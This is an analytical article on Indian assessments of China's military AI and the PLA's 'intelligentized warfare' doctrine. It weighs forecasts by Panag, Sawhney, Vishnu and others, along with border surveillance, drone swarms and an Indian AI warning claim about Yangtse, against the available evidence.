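# How India Judges China's Military AI Lead and the PLA's "Intelligentized" Warfare

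## Before Galwan: what the PLA planned and how India first read it

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have made artificial intelligence central to their plans for future war. Indians disagree about how large a lead this gives China. In 2022 H. S. Panag, a retired lieutenant general and former head of the Indian Army's Northern Command, estimated in ThePrint's *China is preparing for a full-spectrum AI war* that India was about a decade behind on land, at sea and in the air, and nearly 15 years behind in cyber, space and electronic warfare. Others think such figures are too high. Most of the argument dates from after June 2020, when Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley in Ladakh, but its vocabulary and much of its evidence are older.

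The Indian and Chinese armies face each other across the Line of Actual Control (LAC), which by India's count runs about 3,500 kilometres, from Ladakh in the west to Arunachal Pradesh in the east. No treaty or shared map defines it. In several places each army patrols up to where it believes the line lies, so their patrols meet.

Much of the Ladakh stretch lies above 4,000 metres. Soldiers from the plains need up to two weeks of staged acclimatisation before they can fight at the highest posts, helicopters carry less in thin air, and snow closes some passes in winter. Ridges block radar, so a force in one valley may be invisible from the next. India's few roads to the line climb over high passes, while the Tibetan plateau on the Chinese side is flatter and easier to drive across. A commander who learns late that the other army is massing therefore cannot make up the lost time, and two extra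 days of warning may decide who holds a ridge. According to Panag, India's army could have fought China to a stalemate in 1962, but it had no border infrastructure to sustain the effort and lost badly.

### The PLA's three words

PLA planners describe military modernization in three stages. Mechanization gives an army engines and armour. Informatization ("informationization" in official English texts) means fighting with networked sensors, communications and precision weapons. Intelligentization, the next stage, adds AI to sensing, command, weapons and logistics, and "intelligentized warfare" is war fought that way.

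In The Hindu's *China's Military Modernisation* (2025), Lieutenant General S. L. Narasimhan, an Indian specialist on China, explains that the PLA drew its terms for future wars from watching other countries fight. PLA leaders saw in the Gulf War of 1991 that they could not fight as the Americans did, and in 1993 they began preparing for "local wars" under high-technology conditions. After the Iraq war of 2003 the phrase became "local wars under informatized conditions", which China made public in its 2004 defence white paper. "Local" goes back to 1985, when Deng Xiaoping judged that future wars would be limited in geography, a description that fits a fight over a Himalayan valley well.

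China's 2015 defence white paper, reproduced in Xinhua's *China's Military Strategy* (2015), changed the wording again, to "winning informationized local wars". *China's New Military Strategy*, an analysis published by MIT's security studies programme, treats this as an evolution of the existing strategy. The white paper placed special emphasis on struggle at sea, which gives little reason to think the plan centred on the Himalayas.

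AI became an explicit military aim in October 2017, when Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's 19th Congress that China would "speed up development of intelligent military". Three months earlier, the government had issued a national AI plan with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, when China was to lead the world in the technology. Those goals apply to the whole economy, and their dates are easy to confuse with the PLA's own target dates.

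Indian writers most often quote the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), which says that war is evolving towards informatized warfare and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese word behind "intelligent" is *zhinenghua*, "intelligentized", as the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* points out. Kartik Bommakanti of the Observer Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, cites Chinese military discussion of the term from 2017, although Panag credits the 2019 white paper with coining it. Bommakanti's *A.I. in the Chinese Military* (2020) also found Chinese officials unsure whether intelligentization was a new stage or merely the last part of informatization. It concluded that the two are inseparable, since AI needs the networks and data that informatization supplies.

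Indian commentary has paid less attention to the paragraph after the famous sentence on intelligentized war. In that paragraph, *China's National Defense in the New Era* says the PLA has "yet to complete the task of mechanization", urgently needs better informatization and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". Some of this modesty may have been useful, because an army that lags can argue for a bigger budget. Even so, in July 2019 the Chinese government was describing intelligentized war as approaching and its own army as two stages short of it.

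### Target dates, and what existed

The dates work the same way. They are aims, and loosely worded ones.

| Target | When set | Aim | AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2012, repeated 2017 | Basic mechanization, major progress in informatization | None |
| 2027, the PLA's centenary | October 2020 | Faster joint development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization | Named, with no threshold |
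| 2035 | 2017 | Modernization "basically" complete | No separate target |
| Mid-century, often given as 2049 | 2017 | "World-class forces" | No separate target |

According to Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, Chinese leaders declared in late 2020 that the first of these goals, mechanization, was "basically accomplished" and added intelligentization to the PLA's guidelines.

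China announced its 2027 goal after the Galwan clash, and many Indian analysts misread it. The *Hindustan Times* reported in November 2020 that China planned a military on a par with America's by 2027. Hart, Glaser and Funaiole (2021) reviewed the Chinese statements for *China's 2027 Goal Marks the PLA's Centennial, Not an Expedited Military Modernization* and found no such goal. The 2020 deadline had passed, so 2027 became the new first step in the three-step plan, and the 2035 date did not change. Panag nonetheless wrote in 2022 that China had set goals for "full-spectrum military exploitation of AI by 2027 and 2035", a standard that does not appear in the published goals.

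Five years later, the Party was still stating intentions. Its October 2025 proposal for the next five-year plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for the PLA to "speed up development of unmanned intelligent combat forces" and build an intelligentized military system. White papers and five-year plans are poor evidence of what a brigade in Tibet can do. However, the Pentagon's December 2025 report found that the PLA was still progressing towards its 2027 goal despite purges, according to Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*.

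Bommakanti compiled the best Indian inventory of PLA equipment from before Galwan. Two items on it were already in use. China had based WZ long-endurance drones in Tibet and flown them during the 2017 standoff at Doklam, near the meeting point of India, China and Bhutan. The GJ-11 stealth drone had entered service by October 2019, according to the *Global Times*, a Party newspaper. The other items were still experiments or designs: old T-59 tanks that engineers were converting to run without crews, small satellites with robotic arms, and cruise missiles that were to carry AI in future. Bommakanti describes many of China's drones as "AI-enabled systems" but also traces them to the American Predator and Reaper, which people fly by remote control. The 2017 drone flights are therefore good evidence of surveillance but weak evidence of AI.

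### One kill chain, step by step

A kill chain is the sequence of detecting a target, deciding whether to strike it, and striking it. Suppose an Indian artillery battery moves into position behind the LAC, and a PLA commander wants to find it and be able to hit it.

Satellites, drones and radars collect far more data than analysts can look at, but software can search all of it. In *Chinese and Russian Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brigadier Pawan Bhardwaj of the Indian Army describes programs that work out where an image was taken without its location data and pick out targets from noisy signals. Such software can cut hours of searching to minutes. But because artillery is much rarer than ordinary trucks, most alarms can be false even when the software is accurate. Suppose it scans 10,000 vehicles, 20 of which belong to artillery units. If it finds 95% of those and wrongly flags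 1% of the others, it reports 19 real targets and about 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is genuine.

The next step is data fusion, which combines the image with a radio intercept and a radar track in what Bhardwaj calls a common operating picture. This spares staff the slow work of calling other headquarters to compare reports. But fusion can also count one battery as two if two sensors detect it at different times. If an outdated radio fix happens to match a photograph of a decoy, the combined picture looks more certain than either input justifies.

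The software then matches weapons to the target, predicts what the enemy will do and recommends several courses of action to the commander. Staff officers might need an hour to do the same. But the PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so a Chinese system has to be trained mostly on exercises and simulations, and any errors in them will affect how it ranks the options.

AI speeds up the decision itself only if the commander trusts its recommendation or lets it choose. People under pressure tend to accept a confident answer from a machine, and a faster process leaves them less time to question it. The PLA is the Party's army, and Bommakanti thought its habit of centralizing command could undermine its use of AI, since the minutes software saves are easily lost while a request goes up to a higher headquarters. Bommakanti found no evidence by early 2020 that China wanted to remove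 humans from decisions altogether.

The strike comes last. Guidance software aboard a missile or drone can find the battery again after it has moved, or continue the attack when jamming cuts the link to the operator. But without that link, nobody can call the weapon back if it has locked on to a fuel truck instead. Sensors then look for damage, and the chain starts over.

Chinese strategists hope above all to move through this loop faster. On the LAC, the first two steps matter most because they also work in peacetime and produce the warning that mountain commanders need. An error in either step can do harm even if no one fires. A false alarm sends troops forward, and the other army's sensors detect the movement.

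### Military-civil fusion

Much of the software in such a chain has civilian origins. With different training, the code that recognizes a customer in a shop can recognize a person from a drone. China draws civilian firms, universities and laboratories into military work through a policy called military-civil fusion. Bommakanti shows that technology once moved in the other direction, citing the 1995 white paper in which the government praised the transfer of military technology to civilian industry. By 2017 Xi was telling the army to take from civilians only what added to "actual combat effectiveness".

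The policy works partly through law. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. But a legal duty to assist does not by itself produce good drone swarms, so much of the policy relies on money and prestige. In September 2017 the PLA's air force announced an open contest for intelligent drone clusters. Tsinghua University, the country's leading technical school, began creating a military AI laboratory under the direction of the Party's Central Military Commission. Chinese technology companies are also under pressure to cooperate, because they depend on officials for licences, contracts and political goodwill that they might lose by refusing.

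The companies still have their own interests. Bommakanti points out that Baidu, the search company, was working with an American AI consortium during the trade war. A strong Chinese AI industry gives the PLA a great deal to draw on, but Indian observers tended to overlook that the PLA still has to buy the products, fit them to old equipment and train soldiers to use them.

### What Indian analysts concluded

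In an early Indian assessment, *India Should Be Ready To Reap Military Potential Of AI*, R. Shashank Reddy (2018) of the think tank Carnegie India judged that India lagged "significantly" behind both the United States and China. Reddy treated it as certain that civilian advances "can and will" serve China's military, and attributed India's lag to its civilian sector, where few universities did comparable research and there was no Alibaba or Baidu to fund it. Reddy saw India's engineers and start-ups as strengths, if the defence ministry could learn to buy from them quickly. Reddy thought AI could keep India ahead of Pakistan and "possibly" counter China, but did not yet see an AI arms race.

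Bommakanti's paper of February 2020 is more detailed and more pessimistic. It rates India's military AI efforts as "modest, if not outrightly negligible" beside China's, and warns that effective use of AI could decisively tilt the balance along the disputed border. In support, it notes that China spent about eight times as much as India on research of all kinds, had seven times as many researchers, and installed 154,000 industrial robots in 2018 to India's 4,800. It also cites a business survey that counted 85% of Chinese companies as active in AI, against 51% of American ones, and did not list India. The survey ranks Austria ahead of Japan, which suggests that it has little bearing on military strength.

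The only military figure is very uncertain. Bommakanti reports that China spent almost $8.5 billion a year on AI, but this is the top of an estimate that started at $2 billion and was made with "very low certainty". The defence share was somewhere between $300 million and $2.7 billion. There was no figure for India. Bommakanti could not establish how much the state's own defence AI laboratory received, and used total research spending as perhaps the best available indicator. China's lead was therefore probably real, and large in the underlying industry, but nobody in India had measured it in military terms. Bommakanti also listed China's weaknesses, including a shortage of talent, poor software platforms and dependence on foreign high-end chips.

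By then India had begun to organize its work on military AI. In February 2018 the Ministry of Defence appointed an AI task force under N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, with Reddy among its members. In 2019 the ministry created two permanent bodies, a Defence AI Council, chaired by the defence minister, to set direction and a Defence AI Project Agency to get projects built. They had little to oversee yet. The most visible product Bommakanti could cite was Muntra, an uncrewed tracked vehicle with versions for surveillance, reconnaissance and mine detection. The two armies fought at Galwan four months after Bommakanti's paper came out.

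## 2020 to 2022: forecasts of defeat after Galwan

On 15 June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with stones and improvised clubs. They did not shoot because of what the Indian newspaper Udayavani describes as a decades-old agreement to keep firearms out of border disputes. Twenty Indians died. DFRLab's *Social media and security dynamics in the ongoing India-China border dispute* (2022) calls the Chinese toll unverified; China later admitted four deaths.

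The Galwan fight involved almost no technology, but Indians began to argue about technology because the PLA had surprised them. Chinese troops had been gathering near the disputed ground since April, and Indian intelligence later concluded that the PLA had planned its intrusions for months, on a mobilization order from Xi Jinping. Analysts wanted to know what else India had missed. The difference in national strength made the question more pressing. According to Brookings (2023), three decades earlier China's economy had been about the same size as India's, and it had since become more than five times as large.

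In ThePrint, Panag cited the surprise as evidence for his estimate that India was nearly 15 years behind in the newer kinds of warfare, and asked how else it could be explained. But an army can be surprised because its sensors fail or because its officers see the troops and misread their purpose, which is not an equipment problem. Tarapore (2020), in *The Army in Indian Military Strategy*, instead blamed a doctrine that left India to choose between doing nothing and risking wars it could not win.

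### Two stories from the plateau

Large parts of the border are closed to the press, and DFRLab found that false stories spread in place of reporting. Some social media users passed off American helicopters as Indian ones in Ladakh, and others presented stills from an Indian film as photographs of captured Chinese soldiers. Two stories about advanced weapons reached a more serious audience.

On 17 November 2020 the British newspaper The Times reported that Chinese troops had driven Indian soldiers off two hilltops with a microwave weapon. Its source was Jin Canrong, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing. Firstpost's *'Fake, baseless'* (2020) recounts that Jin had reportedly told a lecture audience that the Indians began to vomit within 15 minutes and fled. The story was consistent with the no-firearms rule, since a microwave beam would have let the PLA retake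 ground without firing a shot.

The Indian Army called the reports "baseless" and "FAKE". The circumstances support this denial, although an army has an interest in denying a defeat. Jin dated the attack to 29 August, the night Indian troops were moving onto several heights south of Pangong lake. In The Federal's *'Fake,' says India on reports of China's 'microwave attack' in Ladakh* (2020), an Indian source asked why China was still demanding that Indian troops leave hills from which it had supposedly already expelled them. No Chinese official confirmed the claim, according to Archis Chowdhury's fact check, *Indian Army Refutes Reports Of Microwave Weapons Used By China At Border* (2020). The reported symptoms are also odd, because the American weapon of this type heats the skin, which should cause burning pain before vomiting.

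The second story was about robots. In late 2021 Srinjoy Chowdhury of the Indian channel Times Now reported that the PLA had moved 88 Sharp Claw tracked vehicles into Tibet, 38 of them to the west near Ladakh, along with 120 Mule-200 carriers, each able to haul about 200 kilograms. He gave no source for these figures and described the vehicles only as able to carry weapons. On 30 December Peter Aitken (2021) of Fox News cited Indian reports of "armed robotic vehicles" and gave the number of Mules as 120 to 300. The Indian think tank CESCUBE then wrote that the PLA itself had announced the deployment of robots with machine guns, although Chowdhury had reported no announcement.

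The PLA does use the Sharp Claw, but the confirmation in Shephard Media's *PLA unsheathes its Sharp Claws* came from the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, and gave no numbers. The evidence for a simpler device in Tibet, an unpowered exoskeleton, was stronger. Janes' *PLA border patrol unit in Tibet using new exoskeleton system* describes state television footage of soldiers in Ngari Prefecture wearing it on patrol at 5,000 metres to help them carry packs of about 20 kilograms. Unlike that report, the robot story includes no place, unit or pictures, so it shows at most that deployment was possible. Shiv Nadar University's *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* later concluded that the PLA had embedded ground robots in its units facing India, but even if correct, that would not confirm the 2021 figures.

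### How India loses in ten days

Pravin Sawhney, a former Indian Army officer who edits the defence magazine FORCE, developed such fears into a full theory of defeat. Soon after the Ladakh crisis, he estimated in *Men Vs Machine* that the PLA hoped to be ready for an intelligentized war against India by the end of 2023. He argued in *The Last War*, a book published in August 2022, that if the two countries fought in the near future, India could lose the war within ten days, along with Arunachal Pradesh and Ladakh.

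The argument starts from the claim that India prepares for war in three domains, land, sea and air, while the PLA also prepares for war in outer space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum (radio, radar and jamming) and near space, the band between about 20 and 100 kilometres up where hypersonic weapons fly. Fighting in these additional domains is a stated Chinese aim, and in 2015 China created a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare. But the comparison understates India's preparations. India shot down one of its own satellites in a 2019 test, and Sawhney himself describes a Defence Cyber Agency that began work that November, though with a modest staff and only defensive tasks.

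In *How Will a India-China War Pan Out?*, an excerpt from the book, Sawhney then describes the PLA attacking networks before soldiers. In this scenario, cyberattacks halt civilian life, corrupt military supply chains and cut field headquarters off from New Delhi, while missiles and jammers disable India's satellites. Attacking an enemy's networks first is a stated Chinese aim, and China's ability to destroy a satellite is documented, but the success of the cyberattack is conjecture. A second excerpt, *How To Prepare For War On A Digital Battlefield*, starts from a former foreign secretary's estimate that India imports over 70% of items such as electronic components from China. It infers that the air force's network, the north-eastern power grid and air traffic control "might" contain Chinese parts, and that those parts could give attackers hidden access. But a page later, it says Indian aircraft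 "will not be able to take off". By the end, it describes autonomous software agents that choose when to strike, and Sawhney writes that the PLA "has these capabilities now" but cites no test, incident or captured code as evidence.

Sawhney's forecast of paralysed mobilization rests on the same inference. The Indian army would requisition trains and civilian aircraft to move troops to the front, but signals would fail, airports would close and the north-east would go dark. The PLA would also blow up the bridges over the Brahmaputra, because the army keeps most of its war stores on the southern bank. Attacking the bridges needs no AI and deserves more attention than the robots. They stand at fixed, known positions within reach of Chinese missiles. Sawhney says that destroying them all would be "no big deal", but does not work out how many missiles it would take or how quickly Indian engineers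 could restore a crossing.

In Sawhney's scenario, the PLA's Rocket Force meanwhile destroys most of India's combat aircraft on the ground, starting with the bases of its best fighters, the Rafale and the Su-30. The size of China's missile force is well documented, and Sawhney recalls a senior officer at India's Eastern Air Command admitting in 2010 that the air force had no answer to it. B. S. Dhanoa, a former air force chief, considered it an asset that India's bases are close together, but Sawhney thinks this makes them better targets. Sawhney writes, however, that China "will build" the extra missiles it needs for India "over time", just as it took three years to prepare for the 1962 war. If China did not yet have those missiles in 2022, the end of 2023 looks very early for it to be ready.

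In Sawhney's scenario, the PLA controls the air within 48 hours, and India's forces are blind within 72. The rest of the war consists of drone and robot attacks and minor clearing operations. The timings are conjecture. Sawhney supports them by citing the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technically superior force broke an experienced army from the air. By his own count, that air campaign took 43 days over open desert. He does not explain why China would need less than a quarter of that time in the Himalayas, where the targets are scattered among ridges.

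The book's evidence is of mixed quality. Sawhney told FORCE that he had drawn mostly on American experts, and on two visits to the Xiangshan Forum, a PLA-supported conference in Beijing. In 2018 he heard a Chinese executive there describe the PLA's plans for AI with "amazing clarity". In 2019 his own talk at the forum was well received, which convinced him that his ideas about robotic warfare were "doable", though the audience's approval is weak evidence of what the PLA can do.

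### February 2024

The book opens with a fictional attack in February 2024. Phones and the internet fail in the prime minister's office just before a virtual summit of the Quad, which groups India with the United States, Japan and Australia. About 15,000 armed drones then arrive in waves, along with humanoid robots and machines "smaller than a bullet" that recognize soldiers' faces and explode in their foreheads. About a week later, China raises its flag over Arunachal Pradesh and Ladakh.

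February 2024 passed without a war between India and China. This neither refutes nor supports Sawhney's main forecast, that India would lose such a war in ten days, because only a war could test it. Sawhney had also said that China would prefer peace as long as India did not cross its red lines, and that being ready for war did not mean China intended to start one.

Parts of Sawhney's scenario can be tested without a war. He said that India's current China policy "will lead to war", and in late 2022 he said a Chinese war over Arunachal Pradesh could come within two years. India kept its ties with the Quad, and no war came in that period. That counts against his reading of Chinese intentions, but it isn't evidence about the military balance. The scenario's equipment is easier to judge. No army had humanoid infantry in February 2024. The tiny killer drones closely resemble those in *Slaughterbots*,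 a film that campaigners against autonomous weapons released in 2017. A drone smaller than a bullet has hardly any room for a battery, let alone one that could power it across a Himalayan valley.

Reviewers disagreed mainly about whether separate technologies could be combined into a working army. Datta (2022), in *India's China war*, examined the premises one at a time and found the case "entirely credible". Drone swarms exist, South Korea has smart machine guns on its northern border, and China makes much of the world's telecommunications equipment. But a gun that works on a guarded border does not show that thousands of machines could cooperate at 5,000 metres under jamming. Datta also repeated the microwave story and, citing Sawhney, wrote that India was tight-lipped about it, although the army had publicly called it fake nearly two years earlier. The Asian Age's *Let's make peace with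 China and Pak, cozy up to Russia* read the book as advice to "quietly capitulate".

Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the opposition Congress party, provided a blurb for the cover of Sawhney's book. The blurb, which ThePrint's *'Important, timely read'* quotes in full, begins "Agree or disagree". Gandhi recommended the book without endorsing the ten-day forecast. He was also an interested party, since he had repeatedly accused Prime Minister Narendra Modi of weakness over Ladakh, and Sawhney quotes him in the book criticizing the government's "obsession with Pakistan".

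### Panag's dates

Panag accepted nearly all of Sawhney's account and disputed only the timing. He thought the PLA would need a decade to acquire the capabilities described in the book, and another decade before it could fight a fully AI-driven war. Counting from 2022, both dates fall well after Sawhney's.

| Stage | Sawhney | Panag |
|---|---|---|
| PLA able to fight the war in the book | End of 2023 | About 2032 |
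| War driven by AI throughout | 2035 | About 2042 |

Sawhney gives 2035 as the date for "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to approve each action. Panag's date of 2042 is seven years after the 2035 goal he attributed to China, so he evidently expected China to be late.

Panag measures India's lag by how long ago China had what India has now. A lag of ten years on land, at sea and in the air puts India in 2022 roughly where China was in 2012, and a lag of nearly 15 years in the four newer domains puts it where China was in about 2007. If India kept China's pace, it would reach China's 2022 level in about 2032 in the first three domains and about 2037 in the other four. By then, on Panag's schedule, the PLA would have the forces that Sawhney describes.

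Panag's figures are a retired officer's judgement, and he does not explain how he reached them. He says that India's forces were on a par with China's in the mid-2000s and that reform has been stagnant since. If that were literally true, the gap would be more than 15 years in every area, so his ten-year figure is low, and he does introduce it with the word "optimistically". The Indian military had also traditionally believed China to be at least a decade ahead, according to Sawhney's book. A late 2021 article in Chanakya Forum accused China of exaggerating its achievements but treated the gap as real. It gave India "breathing space for another decade" because China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that target is for China's whole economy and does not measure how long India will be safe.

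Panag's conclusion was less bleak than Sawhney's. He wanted India to use diplomacy to gain the decade it needed, give up the idea of fighting China and Pakistan at once, hand counter-insurgency to the police and levy a tax to bring its defence budget up to China's. With reform on that scale, he had "absolutely no doubt" that India could hold China to a stalemate. His model was Ukraine, which rebuilt its army after 2014 and stopped Russia in 2022.

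### Naravane, Sawhney and Ukraine

General M. M. Naravane, who had retired as army chief earlier that year, drew lessons from Ukraine in *Preparing For Wars Of Tomorrow*, published in The Times of India (Naravane, 2022). He argued that armies are unjustly accused of preparing for the last war, because it is "near impossible to predict the character of future wars". The tank and the radar had met needs that soldiers already understood, he wrote, whereas now products came first and armies had to work out how to use them. According to ThePrint's *Why military is more for asserting political will*, he also questioned the future of large tank formations, big warships and manned aircraft, and argued that the aim of any war was still to control territory. He was therefore not simply a traditionalist, although as army chief he had told StratNews Global, in *Conventional Wars Here To Stay As Ukraine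 Conflict Has Shown*, that technology could never replace boots on the ground.

Sawhney answered him in the news site The Wire. His best argument was that Indian drones might work against Pakistan but could not get through Chinese jamming, lasers and microwave weapons on the LAC. Drones depend on radio links and satellite navigation, so the side that controls the spectrum can stop the other side's drones from flying. Sawhney also called the Indian Army's show of 75 swarming drones in January 2021 "stage-managed", citing a retired lieutenant general who said that the operator had rehearsed it 15 times. Rehearsal is normal before any display, but it does make the show weak evidence of a usable weapon. Chinese displays call for the same skepticism, which Sawhney seldom shows.

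Contrary to what one might expect, Naravane doubted the future of tanks, while Sawhney said that AI would make old platforms more useful. Sawhney went much further on infantry, saying that the PLA no longer needed soldiers on the ground in combat, though a few paragraphs later he assigned it about 150,000 airborne troops for mopping up.

The disagreement is mostly about which past war a war in the Himalayas would resemble. Sawhney expected something like Iraq in 1991, with a major power fighting a medium one and the outcome settled in the first three days. Panag and Naravane both compared it to Ukraine. Russia began that invasion much as Sawhney expects China to begin its own, with a cyberattack on a satellite network and missile strikes on air bases, but Ukraine's government and air force kept working. Sawhney replied that Russia had held back most of its strength and that Ukraine survived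 because of NATO intelligence and weapons, and Starlink, the American satellite internet service. He may be right, but then foreign help can decide whether a country survives the opening attack, which is hard to reconcile with his book's advice that India not prepare to fight alongside the United States.

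## 2022 to 2026: surveillance and drones at the border

Sawhney and Panag argued about how a war would go. In *Meeting China’s Militarisation of AI* (2026), Prakash Nanda, an Indian editor and commentator on strategic affairs, also considers what AI could do for the PLA in peacetime. Nanda thinks it could let China keep up pressure in Ladakh and Arunachal Pradesh with fewer visible troops and still mobilize quickly.

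### How fewer soldiers could do the same job

Suppose a PLA battalion guards ten passes, and an Indian patrol needs six hours to climb to any of them. If the Chinese see the patrol only when it reaches the top, they need soldiers on every pass. But if a sensor detects it at the bottom, one company in the rear that can drive to any pass in four hours can cover all ten, provided the Indians climb only one at a time.

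Most of this saving comes from the sensor and the road. AI helps because cameras and radars on ten passes produce far more data than a few soldiers can monitor. Software can learn how many trucks arrive at an Indian post in an ordinary week, when patrols leave and which radios are on, then alert someone when the pattern changes. It can also combine sensors that have different weaknesses. Cloud blocks a satellite's camera, and a ground sensor may not distinguish a patrol from a herd of yaks. If the ground sensor goes off on a day when Indian patrols usually come, a patrol is the more likely cause, and a drone can check. With several years of patrol records, the PLA might predict when a patrol will arrive and have its own soldiers waiting.

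This would also leave India with fewer visible signs of China's presence, such as tents near the line, so an analyst who counts them might wrongly conclude that the pressure had eased.

The argument is a plausible inference. Nanda writes "could" and "may", and names no Chinese unit or site on the LAC that works this way. His account of what the PLA is developing relies on Jingdong Yuan of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, who lists decision-support software, predictive algorithms and the tracking of moving objects. Nanda also expects poor data, command culture, a shortage of chips and machine error to hold the PLA back. He wants India to build the same kind of system, combining data from satellites, drones, ground sensors and patrols.

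The public evidence is much better for some Chinese equipment than for the software behind it.

| Claim about the PLA near the LAC | Best public evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It flies long-endurance surveillance drones from Tibet | Flights during the 2017 Doklam standoff; satellite images of a WZ-7 drone at Bangda airbase in December 2022 | Observed deployment |
| It has based stealth drones in Tibet | Satellite images of GJ-11s at Shigatse in 2025 | Observed deployment |
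| Its border patrols use exoskeletons | Chinese television pictures of one unit | State-media footage |
| It has armed robots facing Ladakh | A 2021 television report that gave no source | Unconfirmed report |
| AI combines its sensor data | Chinese research aims and doctrine | Inference |
| It has drone swarms ready to use there | Chinese contests and doctrine | Inference |

A photograph of a parked drone doesn't show how the PLA sorts the images the drone collects. Exercises could provide some of this information, but Indian writers seldom cite a specific one. Major Vishnu RJ, a serving Indian artillery officer, writes in CENJOWS's *India and China in an Era of Algorithmic Warfare* that the PLA's new doctrine emphasizes realistic training, but he names no exercise in Tibet.

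### Swarms in thin air

The drones in a swarm share their positions and divide up the targets among themselves, and if the defender shoots one down, another can take over its target. Vishnu expects the PLA to begin with a "mothership", a crewed fighter that directs several drones, and later move to swarms that overwhelm the defence by numbers.

Indian officials worry most about the cost of stopping drones. B. K. Das, a director general at India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), warned of saturation attacks by cheap drones in The Week's *Why using an S-400 against a cheap drone doesn't add up* (2026). The S-400 is India's Russian-made long-range air defence system. General N. S. Raja Subramani, the Chief of Defence Staff (CDS) and India's most senior military officer, made the same point that November. At the prices in the headline of Hindustan Times' *‘Million-dollar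 missile’ vs '$3,000 drone’* (2026), one missile costs as much as about 330 drones.

A $3,000 drone may not get far in the Himalayas. At 5,000 metres the air is only about 60% as dense as at sea level. A quadcopter needs about 29% more power to hover there, because hover power is proportional to the inverse square root of air density. A drone that flies for 30 minutes at sea level would last about 23. If cold cuts the battery's capacity by 30%, a reasonable guess for a hard winter night, flight time falls to about 16 minutes. At 15 metres per second that gives a one-way range of under 15 kilometres, against 27 at sea level, and climbing over a ridge shortens it further. Thin air also leaves the motors less thrust for carrying a warhead. Winged drones cope better because they can fly faster to make up for the thin air, but they are harder to launch and recover on a mountainside.

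If the defender jams the radio links between the drones, the swarm breaks up into individual machines, each following its last instructions. If satellite navigation also fails, a drone can compare the ground below with stored pictures, but fresh snow changes how the ground looks. Ridges can shield a low-flying drone from a jammer, though they may also cut it off from the rest of its swarm. More autonomy on board would help with all of these problems, so better Chinese AI would make a real difference, although it would not improve the battery.

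These limits apply equally to India, which has bought swarms of its own. Joshi (2026), in *AI in Modern Warfare*, reports that the army acquired its first offensive swarm in February 2023 from NewSpace Research and Technologies, a Bengaluru start-up. The drones can reportedly strike at least 50 kilometres inside enemy territory and home in on moving armour, but Joshi does not say at what altitude. The air force has ordered 200 AI-powered drones from another Indian company for swarm attacks. A brief from Singapore's Institute of South Asian Studies (ISAS, 2026) also describes growing Indian investment in drones, counter-drone systems and satellites to watch contested borders.

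### A forecast from 2024

Vishnu's study contains the most specific Indian timetable for intelligentized warfare on the LAC. It first appeared in August 2024 in the journal of the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies (CENJOWS), an Indian military think tank, but the views are his own. The study predates India's 2025 fighting with Pakistan and the 2026 face-offs in Arunachal.

Vishnu thinks the PLA will be able to fight this way in a limited area for a limited time by 2030. By 2040 it could fight this way for longer, and by 2050 it could do so across India's northern borders with autonomous weapons. Under his plan, India would become able to counter the limited version between 2030 and 2035. If both sides kept to his schedule, India could be exposed for up to five years.

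His first date falls between Sawhney's and Panag's, but he doesn't explain how he reached it. He starts from the PLA's targets for 2035 and for becoming a world-class force, which he puts at 2047 rather than the usual 2049, and spaces his three stages ten years apart. He also doesn't define "limited area" or "limited duration", so a single day of coordinated drone strikes in 2030 could count as fulfilling his forecast.

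As part of his evidence, he cites a police surveillance network of almost 600 million cameras in Chinese cities that reportedly recognizes faces with 99.8% accuracy. He argues that China is using data on its own population to refine algorithms for the battlefield. The software skills would carry over, but the accuracy figure would not. Street cameras film bare faces from a few metres away, and the system compares them with official photographs. A drone over Ladakh would have to identify hooded figures from kilometres away, with no register of Indian patrols to match them to.

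He is more cautious about Chinese armour. Its use in eastern Ladakh impressed him, but he notes that the mountains leave it few routes and suggests that India cover those routes with anti-tank units that use AI.

### What the Army says it predicted at Yangtse

On 9 December 2022, Chinese soldiers tried to take ground that India held at Yangtse, north-east of Tawang in Arunachal Pradesh. Indian troops pushed them back in a brawl that injured men on both sides.

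In February 2026, Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that a cheap, locally developed AI system had picked up early signs of a Chinese build-up and helped India foil an "unprecedented" attempt. Rana heads the Strategic Forces Command, which manages India's nuclear weapons, and earlier led a corps responsible for the LAC in Arunachal. The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit* does not give the place or date of the incident. Joshi identifies it as the one at Yangtse and adds that people had previously assumed the warning came from the United States.

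Both accounts could be true. American intelligence might have alerted India first, or the Indian software might have worked partly on American images. A press digest that DRDO compiled that December also lists a ThePrint report on satellite images of a major Indian and Chinese build-up at Yangtse over the previous year. The software may have helped with the timing, but a careful analyst with good images already had reason to watch Yangtse.

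Rana's claim is hard to judge because he published no record of the tool's other warnings. If it raised an alarm in half of all weeks, it had an even chance of predicting Yangtse by luck. With alarms that frequent, commanders would soon wear out their troops if they sent them up to the ridges each time, and might learn to ignore the alarms, including the correct one. The tool may also have missed other Chinese moves, which a general speaking at a technology summit has little reason to mention.

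Prevention makes the record even harder to interpret. Business Today (2026) reported Rana's claim that AI had prevented Chinese incursions in Arunachal. If the PLA sees Indian reinforcements arrive and calls off an incursion, the log shows an alarm with no incursion after it, just as it would for a false alarm. Yangtse is a better case because the Chinese did come. To show that the tool works, the Army would need to say how many alarms the tool raised, how many Chinese moves followed, how many came without warning, and whether it predicted Chinese moves better than the analysts already on the job.

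India may not be well equipped to run such a test. At an August 2026 seminar held by the Centre for Land Warfare Studies, the Army's think tank, speakers agreed that AI had become an operational requirement. The event report, CLAWS (2026), lists execution, testing infrastructure and coordination as the main constraints, rather than scientific talent.

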